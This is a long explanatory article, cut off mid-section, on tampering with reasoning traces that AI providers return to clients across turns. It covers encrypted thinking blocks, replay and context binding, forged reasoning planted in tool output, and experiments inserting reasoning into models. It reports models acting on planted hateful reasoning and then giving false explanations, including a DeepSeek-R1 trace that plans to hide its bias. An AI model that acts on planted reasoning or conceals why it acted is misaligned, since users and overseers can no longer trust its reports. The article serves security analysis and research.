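# Tampering with reasoning traces passed back to models across conversation turns

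## How a model's reasoning leaves the server and comes back

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called its reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. In the trace, the model restates the problem, tries approaches, abandons the ones that fail and checks its results. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run these models on their own servers and sell access through an API, a fixed format for customers' programs to send requests and receive responses. When a conversation runs over several requests, many of these APIs send the trace to the customer's program, usually encrypted, and the program is supposed to return it with the next request.

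A record of the model's reasoning therefore sits on somebody else's computer between requests. Tampering means changing, inventing, moving or removing that record, or writing ordinary text that passes for it. Somebody who plants false reasoning might steer a model into an action its user never asked for. Genuine reasoning can also leak when it is in the wrong place. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes how a user could edit the conversation that precedes an encrypted trace and get the company's model, Claude, to print the hidden text. Such text is useful for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs or reasoning of another.

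### Turns and tool calls

Suppose a travel company builds a booking agent on a provider's API. An agent is a model that can call tools, in this case a flight search and a booking function. The company's program, called the client, runs the tools and passes messages between the traveller and the model. The conversation has three turns. Each turn consists of one message from the traveller and everything the model produces up to its finished reply.

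In the first turn the traveller asks for a flight from Lisbon to Oslo under €300. The model reasons about what to look for and writes a call to the flight search. It cannot run the search itself, so its output stops there. The client runs the search and sends the results in a second request. The model reasons that the cheapest itinerary leaves 35 minutes to change planes and recommends a €240 flight instead. In the second turn the traveller tells the agent to book that flight. The model reasons that the traveller has agreed to the price, calls the booking tool, gets a confirmation number through the client and reports that the seat is booked. In the third turn the traveller asks why the agent passed over the cheaper flight.

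The three turns have taken five requests because each tool call adds a request. Anthropic's *Thinking* treats the whole tool-use loop (reasoning, call, result, more reasoning, reply) as a single assistant turn, even though the tool result arrives in the format of a user message. The model stops mid-response for the search and needs its earlier reasoning to continue, so Anthropic requires clients to return the reasoning complete and unmodified within a loop. Once a turn is over, it recommends returning the reasoning but lets clients leave it out. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* likewise asks developers to send back all reasoning, tool calls and tool results since the last user message.

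Losing the reasoning can lower a model's scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test on unfamiliar puzzle games in which the benchmark's standard software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with that software. It scored 38.3%, with a sixth as much output, when OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the benchmark's organiser, ARC Prize, reports a gap for a later model. At its highest effort setting, the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only notes it had chosen to write, and 98.6% with hidden reasoning preserved and compaction on. At the low setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. Both comparisons changed two things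 at once, so neither isolates the effect of keeping the reasoning. Still, the gaps explain why providers would rather find a safe way to send reasoning back and forth than discard it.

### Who keeps the conversation

The model itself keeps nothing from one request to the next. Somebody has to store the conversation and supply it again each time.

With a stateful API, the provider stores the conversation history. In OpenAI's API, a client can refer to an earlier response by its identifier or attach a stored conversation, and then send only the new input (*Conversation state*). OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default but sets no such limit on stored conversations. It still bills for the earlier input at every step because the model still has to process it.

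With a stateless API, the provider keeps no record of the conversation, so the client resends the whole history with each request. Anthropic's API works this way by default, according to *Using the Messages API*. Anthropic's *Release notes* say that on 2 November 2026 it began testing a stateful alternative called message threads, which expire five minutes after their last request.

A provider can encrypt reasoning that it does not want the customer to read and send it to the client to store. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), traces this practice to conversations that the provider does not keep as persistent sessions. Some customers, for instance, have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the provider does not store their conversations. The reasoning passes between client and provider in reasoning blocks, which Anthropic calls thinking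 blocks and OpenAI calls reasoning items. Only the provider can decrypt the full content of an encrypted reasoning block, though a readable summary may come with it.

In the fifth request, the travel company's client sends all the items it has stored, in the following order. There are three reasoning blocks because the model skipped reasoning before its short reply in the second turn.

| | Item | Produced by | Form |
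|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions and list of tools | Travel company | Plain text |
| 2 | Request for a flight under €300 | Traveller | Plain text |
| 3 | Block A: what to search for | Model | Encrypted |
| 4 | Call to the flight search | Model | Plain text |
| 5 | Search results | Search tool | Plain text |
| 6 | Block B: why the short connection is risky | Model | Encrypted |
| 7 | Recommendation of the €240 flight | Model | Plain text |
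| 8 | Instruction to book it | Traveller | Plain text |
| 9 | Block C: price agreed, go ahead | Model | Encrypted |
| 10 | Call to the booking tool | Model | Plain text |
| 11 | Confirmation number | Booking tool | Plain text |
| 12 | Reply that the seat is booked | Model | Plain text |
| 13 | Question about the cheaper flight | Traveller | Plain text |

The encryption covers only the reasoning blocks. Ten of the thirteen items are ordinary text that the client can rewrite, including the model's visible replies. Anthropic tells developers that they can write earlier assistant messages themselves.

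The answer to the traveller's last question is in block B. If the client has lost that block, the model can reread the search results and work out a plausible reason, but it no longer has the reason it acted on.

### What reaches the model

When the request arrives, the provider's server decrypts the three blocks and joins everything into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Special markers divide the sequence by role. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, a 2026 paper on how models tell these roles apart, defines a token's role by the markers that enclose it and uses five roles: system instructions, user text, reasoning, the assistant's reply, and tool output.

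The model receives only the text, with no key and no log of which tokens it produced, and it keeps no record of generating any of them.

A model therefore cannot check a cryptographic code itself, so the server has to do it beforehand. According to Anthropic, the server uses the encrypted field to verify that Claude generated the block, and decrypts that field to rebuild the reasoning for the prompt. If the API left out a block's readable summary, the server ignores any text a client puts in its place. If the server accepts a wrong block, the model receives its text between the same markers as genuine reasoning. The model can then judge the text's origin only by its wording and how well it fits the rest of the conversation.

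### What encryption can guarantee

Ordinary encryption hides a message but doesn't necessarily reveal whether somebody has altered it. McGrew (2008), in *Authenticated Encryption*, defines authenticated encryption as encryption that also provides a way to check a message's integrity and authenticity. It depends on a key, which is a secret string of bits. In this setting, only the provider holds the key, and the client doesn't need it because the client only stores the encrypted result.

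The usual form takes four inputs, which RFC Editor's *Properties of Authenticated Encryption with Associated Data (AEAD) Algorithms* lists as a key K, a nonce N, associated data A and a plaintext P. In simplified notation:

C = Encrypt(K, N, A, P)

P or "reject" = Decrypt(K, N, A, C)

Here P is the reasoning trace and C is the sealed version that the client receives. The nonce is a value that must differ every time the provider encrypts something under the same key. Associated data, A, is information that the scheme protects against change without hiding it. Decryption fails unless the server supplies the same A that was used for encryption. For example, the provider could use the travel company's account number as A. When a block comes back, the server takes the account number from the request that carried it. If another company sent the request, the numbers differ and the server rejects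 the block. According to the documentation of the cryptographic library Mirage, the purpose of associated data is to prevent the same ciphertext from being used at a different location.

Block B can have five distinct security properties. Confidentiality means that the travel company cannot read it. Integrity means that nobody has changed the block since the provider sealed it, and authenticity means that it was the provider who sealed it. Authenticated encryption supplies these first three. Context binding ties the block to the account, model or preceding conversation that produced it, but only if the provider chooses to include those things in the check. Freshness means that the block is current, not an old one that somebody has sent again.

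An authentic block can be copied into the wrong conversation. Block C contains the model's conclusion that the traveller has agreed to the price and that it should go ahead. Somebody copies it, byte for byte, into a conversation where a second traveller has only asked what flights cost. If the provider has not bound the block to its context, decryption succeeds, because the provider produced the block and nobody has altered it. The nonce doesn't prevent this, because the rule against repeating it applies when the provider encrypts, and decryption gives the same result however many times the same block arrives. Green saw this in practice when he got errors for altered blocks but none for old blocks that he replayed unmodified.

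Context binding would stop that copy, and Anthropic now runs a check of this kind on its newest models. Freshness is harder to enforce. The standard defense against replay is to accept each message only once, but a stateless API needs the client to resend earlier messages. In the travel conversation, block A legitimately goes back to the server four times. A context check doesn't ensure freshness either. If the client restores a saved copy of the conversation that ends just after block C, before the booking, the block passes the check because everything before it matches, even though it is out of date. The model could then book a second seat.

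### Kinds of tampering

Editing a block means changing its content, for example by raising the price limit recorded in block A. Forging a block means writing one that the model never produced. An attacker can do either with a text editor if the API returns reasoning as plain text and does not check it. If the API uses authenticated encryption, the attacker needs the key or a flaw in the scheme. When an edit or forgery succeeds, the model receives inserted reasoning, which is text that someone else has placed in the part of the input reserved for the model's own reasoning.

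An attacker doesn't need a key to replay a genuine, unmodified block at a different point in the conversation, or in a different conversation, account or model from the one that produced it. The attacker can also replay a block without moving it. If the client leaves block C in place but rewrites the traveller's earlier messages, the block no longer follows the conversation that produced it.

It is less clear when dropping a block counts as tampering, since the rules often permit it. Anthropic lets clients omit reasoning from finished turns, but not a block between two they keep. Its API also drops blocks the chosen model cannot read. But if a client removes block B, the model is left with a recommendation and no grounds for it. The remaining blocks still decrypt correctly, so checking each block separately would miss the gap.

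A chain-of-thought forgery imitates reasoning without using a reasoning block. The attacker writes text in a user message or tool output that looks like the model's own reasoning. In the travel example, the attacker could be an airline that controls how its flights are described in the search results. The airline needs no key, no account with the provider and no access to the client. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the server handles the description as tool output throughout. The model may still mistake the description for its own reasoning, since *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* reports that models can internally represent injected text as the role it imitates, whatever markers enclose it.

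## 2024 to early 2026: providers hide the reasoning and return it encrypted

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Customers' programs received the model's answer but not its reasoning, so they had no reasoning to tamper with or send back. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, called it frustrating that customers paid for reasoning tokens they could not see.

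*Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives OpenAI's reasons for hiding the traces. The company wanted to be able to monitor the reasoning, for instance for signs that a model was manipulating its user. Monitoring works best if the model writes freely, so OpenAI chose not to train the traces to follow its policies or to please readers, and it did not want to show users the resulting text. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. It did not explain the competitive advantage, but a rival could use readable traces for distillation, which means training its own model on them.

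OpenAI conceded that hiding the traces had disadvantages. To make up for some of them, it taught the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer and showed users a model-written summary of the trace. The monitoring argument alone does not require hiding the traces from developers, since OpenAI could have monitored untrained traces on its own servers and also passed them to developers. The case for hiding them rests more on competition and the risk of publishing unfiltered text.

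### Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows its reasoning

Five months later, Anthropic made the opposite choice and let customers read the raw reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025. In *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), Anthropic argued that a visible trace helps people understand and check an answer. It also said its researchers had already looked for deception by using contradictions between a model's private reasoning and its replies.

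Like OpenAI, Anthropic had not applied some of its training to the traces, in its case the training that gives Claude its usual character. It warned that the reasoning might therefore seem detached and would contain wrong or half-formed ideas. It was also unsure whether the traces were faithful, because models often acted on factors they never mentioned. It worried that attackers could study the traces to find ways around the model's safeguards, though Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes the evidence for this as anecdotal. The company called the visible traces a research preview and kept the option of hiding them in later models.

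A thinking block from Claude 3.7 Sonnet consisted of a readable trace and a field called the signature. When a client sends a block back, the API uses the signature to verify that Claude generated it, according to *Thinking encryption* from AWS, the Amazon cloud business that also sells access to Claude. Customers could read the reasoning, but if they used tools, they had to return the latest turn's blocks complete and unmodified.

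Even then, Anthropic hid some of the reasoning. When its safety systems flagged part of a trace, the API encrypted some or all of the block and returned it as a redacted thinking block with no readable text. Anthropic said the likely topics were child safety, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, and that it aimed to do this rarely.

Redaction hid the reasoning from the customer but not from the model. The client returned the encrypted block with its next request, and the server decrypted it so that Claude could continue with its full reasoning. Anthropic wanted Claude to keep the redacted steps because a harmless answer can depend on steps that look harmful. For example, a model helping a hospital secure its network may have to work out how somebody would attack it.

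Redacted blocks have a different label from ordinary ones, and Anthropic warns that a program that keeps only blocks labelled "thinking" will silently drop them. According to AWS, Claude 4 models do not produce redacted blocks, but in its current documentation Anthropic still tells developers to handle them.

### Summaries take the place of the readable trace

Anthropic stopped showing raw reasoning with the Claude 4 models of May 2025. Its API now returns a summary instead, and no setting returns the raw trace. Anthropic says it aims to prevent misuse while keeping the benefits of the reasoning. A separate model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. Customers still pay for the full reasoning, so the token count on the bill doesn't match the text they can read. On Claude Opus 4.7 and later models, the summary field is empty by default, and the answer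 starts sooner because the server doesn't send the reasoning text first.

The signature field holds the full reasoning in encrypted form, so a thinking block can contain both a summary for the customer and the full trace for the model.

Suppose the travel company's agent runs on one of these models, and block B comes with a summary saying that the cheapest itinerary leaves too little time to change planes. The company changes the summary to say that the flight was full, then sends the block back. The edit should make no difference to Claude, because the server takes the reasoning from the signature, as it does when a client fills in a readable field that arrived empty.

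Anthropic asks clients to return every part of a block unchanged, but the cryptographic protection seems to cover only the opaque fields. Matthew Green reported in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* that he could not change any of those fields or swap in fields from other blocks, but could alter everything else. A company that keeps summaries as a record of why its agent acted should therefore take its own steps to protect them, because the server's check on the encrypted trace won't show whether somebody has rewritten a summary.

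Green also thought the fields looked like authenticated encryption. To him, the "signature" did not appear to contain a digital signature, which anyone can check with a public key. The fields' 12-byte nonces suggested GCM or ChaCha, two common encryption schemes, and he thought 12 bytes was probably a bit too short.

The length matters because a nonce must not repeat under the same key. Twelve bytes are 96 bits. If a server picks such nonces at random, the chance of at least one repeat among q blocks is roughly

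q² / 2⁹⁷

For a trillion blocks this is about 1 in 160,000. A provider can limit the risk by changing keys regularly, which resets q to zero. Green expressed a reservation about the safety margin but did not report a break.

Anthropic notes that signatures are significantly longer in Claude 4 and later models than in earlier ones. It gives no reason for the change, but one possible explanation is that the earlier signatures only had to authenticate a trace that the client returned in readable form, while the later ones have to contain the trace itself.

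### OpenAI and Google give clients sealed reasoning

By the spring of 2025, OpenAI's API could already carry reasoning from one request to the next, but OpenAI could not store reasoning for customers with zero-data-retention agreements. On 21 May 2025, in *New tools and features in the Responses API*, the company announced encrypted reasoning items for these customers. It said that reusing reasoning between tool calls would improve results and reduce token use and costs for models such as o3 and o4-mini.

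The same release added reasoning summaries to the API at no extra charge. OpenAI offered them for debugging, auditing and building better products. As with Claude, the encrypted item was meant for the model to use in place of the summary, which was written for people.

A client has to ask for the encrypted version. OpenAI describes the setting as a way to continue a conversation when the client has switched off storage or its organisation has zero data retention. In *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer had assumed that the encrypted item would contain the state of the conversation, and others explained that the client also had to resend the earlier messages.

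Google's equivalent is the thought signature. By June 2025, when the current models were Gemini 2.5, Google's *Gemini thinking* described the signature as an encrypted representation of the model's internal thought process. Clients could also request a readable summary of the thoughts. Google attaches the signature to a piece of the model's output, such as a tool call or a passage of text, while Anthropic and OpenAI return the reasoning as a separate item.

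Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* compares the signature to a saved state that lets the model resume its reasoning after a tool has run. In one example, a user asks the model to check a flight and book a taxi if the flight is late. The model's call to the flight checker comes with one signature. After the result arrives, the model calls the taxi service, and that call comes with a second signature. When the client reports that the taxi is booked, it must send back both signatures. If the model makes two calls at once, such as checking the weather in Paris and in London, only the first call has a signature.

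With Gemini 2.5, developers returned the signatures mostly to get good results. Google made this compulsory during tool use with Gemini 3, which it released in November 2025, and its *Thought Signatures* tells developers to send the signatures back exactly as received. Google said it made the rule stricter to improve performance. It also published a way to skip the check for tool calls that Gemini did not generate, such as those in a conversation that began on another company's model, but called this a last resort because it lowers the quality of the results. Because developers can skip the check, it can catch those who lose a signature by mistake but cannot prove that Gemini made every tool call in the history.

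### What the checks rejected

A server that finds a fault in a returned block can reject the whole request, usually with a "400" error, the web's standard code for an invalid request. It can also drop or ignore the part it doesn't accept and continue. Providers did both, depending on the fault. The Anthropic entries draw on the company's *Troubleshooting thinking* and its general guide.

| Provider | What the client sends | What happens |
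|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A signature that is cut short, altered or empty | Error: invalid signature |
| Anthropic | Blocks in the latest assistant message that do not match the originals | Error: blocks cannot be modified |
| Anthropic | New text in a readable field that arrived empty | Server ignores the text |
| OpenAI | Encrypted reasoning from another organisation | Error: organisation does not match |
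| Google, Gemini 3 | A tool call in the current turn without its required signature | Error |
| Google, Gemini 3 | A text reply without its signature | Request succeeds, but quality may fall |
| Google | A signature from an incompatible model | Request succeeds, but the model does not receive the old reasoning |

Anthropic's second error can mislead developers about where the fault is. It refers to the latest assistant message, but the mismatch can be in any assistant message.

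The OpenAI error became known because customers encountered it without tampering with anything. LiteLLM makes software that companies use to spread their requests over several accounts. In February 2026, three of its staff, Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), reported that follow-up requests failed when the software sent them to a different OpenAI organisation, or a different region of Microsoft's Azure cloud, from the one that had produced the reasoning. OpenAI's error message was that the organisation recorded in the encrypted content did not match the target.

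That was a form of context binding. It stopped one customer's reasoning from working in another customer's account, but it didn't prevent a customer from moving a block between two of its own conversations. Replay tests in May 2026 showed that servers accepted genuine blocks in the wrong conversation.

According to a later version of Google Cloud's *Thought signatures*, the signatures do not expire, so a developer can store a conversation and resume it in another session, even a month later. This convenience weakens freshness, because the server cannot use a signature's age as grounds for rejecting it.

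Anthropic restricted a related technique called prefill, in which a developer writes the beginning of Claude's turn and Claude continues from there. Earlier models accepted prefill only when thinking was off. Models from Claude 4.6 onward, the first released in early 2026, always reject a prefilled final turn. Developers can still write earlier assistant messages.

### Old reasoning stays in the conversation

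For most of 2025, when a user sent Claude a new message, the server removed the reasoning from all earlier turns before passing the conversation to the model. AWS's *Extended thinking* told developers they didn't need to delete old reasoning blocks themselves, because Anthropic's API would ignore them.

Anthropic changed the rule with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. That model and later Opus models keep the reasoning from all earlier turns by default, as do Sonnet models starting with version 4.6 and Haiku models starting with version 5.5.

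One benefit of keeping old reasoning in the conversation is lower cost. A server can save its work on the beginning of a conversation and reuse it for the next request, as long as the beginning stays the same. Removing old reasoning changes the text, so the server can't reuse some of the saved work. However, if the old reasoning is kept, it takes up space in the model's input, and the customer pays for it.

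In the third turn of the travel example, a model under the older rule receives none of the three reasoning blocks, even if the client returns them all. Opus 4.5 receives block B and can answer the traveller's question from it.

Keeping old reasoning also lets a wrong block affect more requests. In a conversation of 20 turns with three requests each, somebody might replace the block that the model produced in the first request. Under the older rule, the model receives the replacement in the next two requests, and then the server removes it. Under the newer rule, the model receives it in all 59 remaining requests, unless the client or the server trims the conversation.

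Edits to ordinary messages also matter more. If the client changes the traveller's price limit in the first message from €300 to €3,000 after the second turn, an older model would receive the new limit in the third turn without any earlier reasoning, while a model that keeps all its reasoning would receive the new limit followed by reasoning about the old one. Every reasoning block would be genuine, but the model might treat its earlier caution about price as a mistake or as a sign of a missing instruction.

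Under the older rule, the server removed the planted reasoning, so any argument in it survived only if the model had repeated it in its visible output. If the planted reasoning had led the model to make a false statement or call the wrong tool, that also stayed in the visible history, and the model could build on it later.

Other providers have made similar changes. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists persisted reasoning as a feature of GPT-5.6, released on 9 July 2026. Google keeps earlier thoughts by default from Gemini 3.5 Flash onwards. It advises clients to return either the full record of thoughts, tool calls and replies or none of it, because a partial record can make the model perform worse.

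### Open-weight models use plain text

This kind of encryption works only if the provider alone runs the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so other people can run the models on their own machines. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, as are many of Moonshot AI's Kimi models and Alibaba's Qwen models. Whoever runs such a model assembles its input tokens and can put any text between the reasoning markers, because there is no provider's server in between to reject it.

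The interfaces to these models also carry the reasoning as plain text. A client that uses tools with DeepSeek's thinking model sends the earlier reasoning back in an ordinary text field of the assistant's message. OpenAI's format also allows plain-text reasoning. The specification of a reasoning item, which a participant posted in *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*, includes a field for encrypted content and a clear-text field for gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model.

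When operators run a model on their own machines, hiding its reasoning has little purpose because they can read the traces. An operator who rewrites those traces is not carrying out an attack, and may want to correct an error or test how the model responds to a different line of thought.

Publishing a model's parameters rules out a universal check on its reasoning, but integrity can still matter to operators, and each can run its own check. For example, a hospital might run a Qwen model as a scheduling agent and store its conversations in a database that several other programs can write to. Somebody who gains control of one of those programs could change the stored reasoning, and the model would receive the changed text as its own. The hospital could prevent this by computing an authentication code for each stored trace with a secret key and checking it before each request. Anthropic's server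 checks integrity for Claude's customers, but the hospital could do so without hiding the text.

### The outage of 23 January 2026

A strict check can also reject requests from honest customers. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) records an incident in which the company's API returned errors for invalid signatures in thinking blocks. Customers can reach Claude through Anthropic's own API, Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex, and each was working normally by itself. The errors occurred when a customer sent one platform reasoning that another had produced.

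Anthropic announced at 05:09 UTC that it had identified the problem. At 05:22 it advised customers not to mix traffic between the platforms, and at 07:32 it reported a fix. It did not publish the cause. The pattern would fit a fault that temporarily kept the platforms from verifying one another's signatures. Anthropic's documentation describes these signatures as compatible across platforms.

The fix worked for new requests but could not repair blocks that clients already held. Anthropic warned that responses received from one platform between midnight and 08:00 UTC might still cause errors if a customer later sent them to another. Anthropic could not correct the faulty records itself, as a provider with a stateful API might have, because they were stored on its customers' computers.

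A customer could avoid the problem for finished turns by leaving out the old reasoning, which Anthropic allows. An agent in the middle of a tool-use loop had fewer options because the API requires the reasoning there. Suppose the travel company's agent calls the booking tool through Bedrock, and its client then sends the confirmation number to Anthropic's own API. The server rejects the request, so the confirmation doesn't reach the model even though the seat is booked. The client can go back to Bedrock and continue, but if it restarts the turn from the traveller's instruction, the agent may book a second seat.

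## 2025 to mid-2026: experiments on reasoning the model did not write

A server's check on reasoning blocks matters only if a block the model did not write would change what the model does. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups tested this by inserting reasoning of their own, mostly into open-weight models, where no provider's server could reject it. The models usually acted on the inserted reasoning and seldom mentioned it. The reason they seldom mentioned it is harder to establish.

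### A planted reason to leave out Einstein

The most direct test is in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 50 requests for a list of five things, such as the greatest scientists of the 20th century or the most famous beverage companies. These requests have no single right answer, but models answer them very consistently. For each request, they identified an item that nearly always appears, such as Einstein or Coca-Cola.

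They then inserted a short first-person passage into the model's reasoning trace, with an instruction to leave out the expected item and a reason for doing so. The extreme reason was always hatred of humans. The plausible reasons depended on the item. One was that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name, and another was that Coca-Cola's marketing had links to unhealthy sugar consumption. The model went on reasoning after the passage, so it could reject the instruction before writing its list. The user's request stayed the same, so the researchers could attribute any large change in the lists to the passage.

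The test covered three open-weight models: DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and the much smaller Qwen3-8B (8 billion parameters). Each model answered each request 100 times with no insertion, 100 times with the extreme reason and 100 times with the plausible one, for a total of 45,000 answers. The table gives the share of answers that still contained the expected item.

| Model | No insertion | Extreme reason | Plausible reason |
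|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% |

The two Qwen models nearly always followed the passage's instruction. DeepSeek-R1 resisted more often, but it was more likely to obey when the reason was hateful than when it was plausible. The hateful passage was in capitals and repeated its instruction. Capitals and a commanding tone don't seem to explain the difference, because DeepSeek-R1 kept the item in 28.1% of its lists when given a milder version of the same reason. Repetition could still explain it, since the milder version also repeated the instruction and the plausible passages gave it only once.

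The researchers also tried lists of three and eight items on ten of the requests, and the effect held. With these lists, the extreme reason lowered the item's share by at least 70 percentage points, and the plausible reason by at least 48.

Editing the trace changed most of the answers, so in this task the trace was not just an explanation produced after the model had settled on an answer. But leaving Einstein off a list breaks no rule and harms nobody. The experiment didn't test whether a planted passage can make a model go against an explicit instruction from its user, as it would if it made the travel company's agent ignore the traveller's price limit.

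### What the models gave as their reason

Next, Hao and colleagues asked each model why it had left the item out. Another model, gpt-oss-20B, judged whether the explanation disclosed the planted reason. An explanation counted as disclosure only if it gave essentially the same reason and presented it as part of the model's own decision. Three people also labelled 500 of the explanations, and the judge's verdicts matched the majority label on 93.6% of them.

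As a control, the researchers chose an item for each request that clearly doesn't belong, such as Newton for a list of 20th-century scientists. They inserted the obvious reason, that Newton lived centuries too early, and then asked why he was missing. The table gives the share of explanations that disclosed the inserted reason.

| Model | Extreme reason | Plausible reason | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
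| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% | 95.2% |

When the models didn't disclose the planted reason, they often gave a different one. They typically explained Einstein's absence by saying that the list favoured people who did most of their work in the 20th century, or that it aimed for a variety of fields.

Hao and colleagues used two more passages to test whether disclosure was low because the models had learned not to repeat hateful language. In the milder version, the model didn't like humans very much, and disclosure stayed between 3.1% and 19.2%. In the other, the reason was a wish to deceive humans, with no hatred, and disclosure was between 2.8% and 19.6%. So neither the tone nor the hatred accounts for the low rates. However, all three passages contain motives that developers train their models not to have, and disclosure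 was much higher for motives that an ordinary assistant could admit to.

Hao and colleagues conclude that the models systematically conceal what influenced them. If that is right, a model can act on bad reasoning and then hide it by giving an acceptable explanation. Their results are also consistent with more innocent explanations, the simplest being that the models no longer had the planted passage when they answered.

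### Whether the planted text was still there

The question about Einstein begins a new turn, and some systems remove earlier reasoning when a new turn begins, as Anthropic's server did for most of 2025. A model on such a system would see its own list and the question, but not its earlier reasoning. It would have to guess at a reason, and a wrong guess would not be concealment. Hao and colleagues do not state whether they kept the earlier reasoning in the input.

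The control cannot show that the models had access to the passage. A model can know that Newton lived too early for the list without a reasoning trace, so it would pass the control even if someone had deleted all its reasoning. The control does show that the judge recognises a disclosure when there is one.

The other results are more informative. Qwen3-235B gave the plausible reason 70.9% of the time, and it could hardly have guessed such specific reasons, like the misuse of Einstein's name, that often. It also admitted to the extreme reason, hatred of humans, 17.9% of the time, and a model asked about a list of scientists would not come up with that by itself. Some conversations in the paper are even clearer. In one, the model tells the user that its private reasoning contained an emotional instruction to avoid Einstein. In another, DeepSeek-R1 recalls its earlier decision and the resentment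 behind it while working out how to answer.

The passage was therefore in the input in at least some conversations, and probably in most, since the paper describes a single procedure for all three models. The evidence is weakest for Qwen3-8B, whose 1.0% result would be about the same if the passage had usually been missing.

The paper is also inconsistent about when the researchers asked the follow-up question. In the description of the method, they asked it only when the expected item was missing from the list. In the account of the results, they asked it after all 30,000 answers with an insertion. If the second account is correct, the models sometimes had to explain why they had left out an item that they had included, and in those cases they had nothing to disclose.

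This could make a large difference for DeepSeek-R1, which kept the item in 43.6% of its lists despite the plausible reason. If every disclosure came from the 56.4% of lists that omitted the item, the disclosure rate among those lists would be 35.3 / 56.4, or about 63%. The same correction raises its rate for the extreme reason only from 5.1% to about 7%. The finding that models rarely admit to the extreme reason holds with or without the correction, but the figures for plausible reasons may be too low.

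### Hiding a reason or making one up

If the models did have the passage in their context, they could still give a false explanation in two ways. A model might identify the passage as the cause and withhold that, or it might give a plausible reason without working out the cause.

One of the printed conversations supports the first account. In its reasoning about the follow-up question, DeepSeek-R1 writes that it cannot reveal its bias and that the user must never know, then plans a respectable explanation. That is hard to call anything but concealment. In a second conversation, though, the reasoning describes the omission as deliberately provocative and never mentions hatred. This could be a cover story, or the model may have reread the conversation and interpreted it more charitably.

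Both conversations also had a system prompt telling the model that its reasoning was private and that users could not see it without the model's permission. A model that withholds its reasoning under this prompt is partly following instructions. The paper doesn't report how often the model mentioned the planted passage in its reasoning before giving an explanation. That figure would best show whether the model was withholding information or guessing.

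Hao and colleagues found further evidence in Qwen3-8B's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers can estimate which direction in a model's activations corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy, the tendency to please the user. Just before Qwen3-8B began an explanation that left out the extreme reason, its activations leaned towards sycophancy, with an average score of +0.250. Before explanations that disclosed the reason, the average was −0.291, close to the −0.260 measured when the researchers had inserted nothing.

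So the two kinds of explanation already differed before the first word. But Qwen3-8B disclosed the extreme reason in only about 1% of at most 5,000 explanations, so the comparison relies on at most about 50 disclosures. A state associated with pleasing people also doesn't show that the model knew the true reason and withheld it.

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) shows that models readily invent explanations when there is nothing to conceal. The experiment altered the visible answers of 19 open-weight models during generation, replacing each "the" with an unrelated word such as "scarf" or "canoe". The model then had to continue from the altered text. Depending on the model, 1% to 46% of answers included a remark that a word was out of place. Fewer than 0.1% included a statement that a word had been substituted.

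The models that commented on the odd word tended to blame a typing error, the user's question or themselves. Gemma 3 27B claimed it had been trying to be playful. Qwen2.5-72B apologised for a slip and explained what it had meant to write. Both treated the word as their own, although neither had a shameful motive to cover up.

Cetoli's figure probably understates how often the models could notice the substitution, because the software kept replacing "the" in their comments about the problem. The models were also fairly small, with at most 72 billion parameters, and many ran in compressed form. Even so, their invented explanations look a lot like those in the Einstein experiment.

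The most accurate explanation a model could give is that its reasoning contains an instruction it doesn't recognise. Under the paper's definition, this would not count as disclosure, because it doesn't present the reason as the model's own decision. The judge's actual instructions were looser, so the judge might have counted it.

The paper's placement test was meant to find out whether the models treat planted text as their own. Hao and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 for the five most important American presidents and inserted a hateful passage telling it to leave out Abraham Lincoln. The model left Lincoln off the list whether the passage was in the user's message, the system prompt or the reasoning section.

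When the passage was in the user's message, the model reasoned that the user wanted Lincoln excluded and later told the user so. When it was in the system prompt, the model attributed the instruction to "the assistant's think section". The model described the omission as its own decision only when the passage was in the reasoning section.

This result comes from one question put to one model. The passage also said that leaving Lincoln out was "my own decision", so the model was partly repeating what it had received. The passage's position still mattered, because the same words in the other two places did not have that effect. But the model also invented a reason when the passage was in the system prompt, where it hadn't treated the instruction as its own, so mistaking planted text for its own thought can't fully explain the false accounts.

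The experiment gives good evidence that models' explanations of their behaviour are unreliable after somebody has tampered with their reasoning. The evidence that they knowingly deceive is weaker and comes mostly from a few conversations with DeepSeek-R1. Whether the agent means to deceive makes little practical difference to the travel company, because questioning it is a poor way to find out whether its reasoning is authentic in either case. If somebody had planted a passage in the agent's reasoning telling it to avoid a certain airline, a traveller who asked why it had passed over the cheaper flight might well get a sensible answer about connection times.

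### Recognising bad reasoning and recovering from it

A model might be expected to do better if the inserted reasoning is plainly useless. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested this with about 2,000 problems in mathematics, science and programming. They prepared four kinds of bad reasoning:

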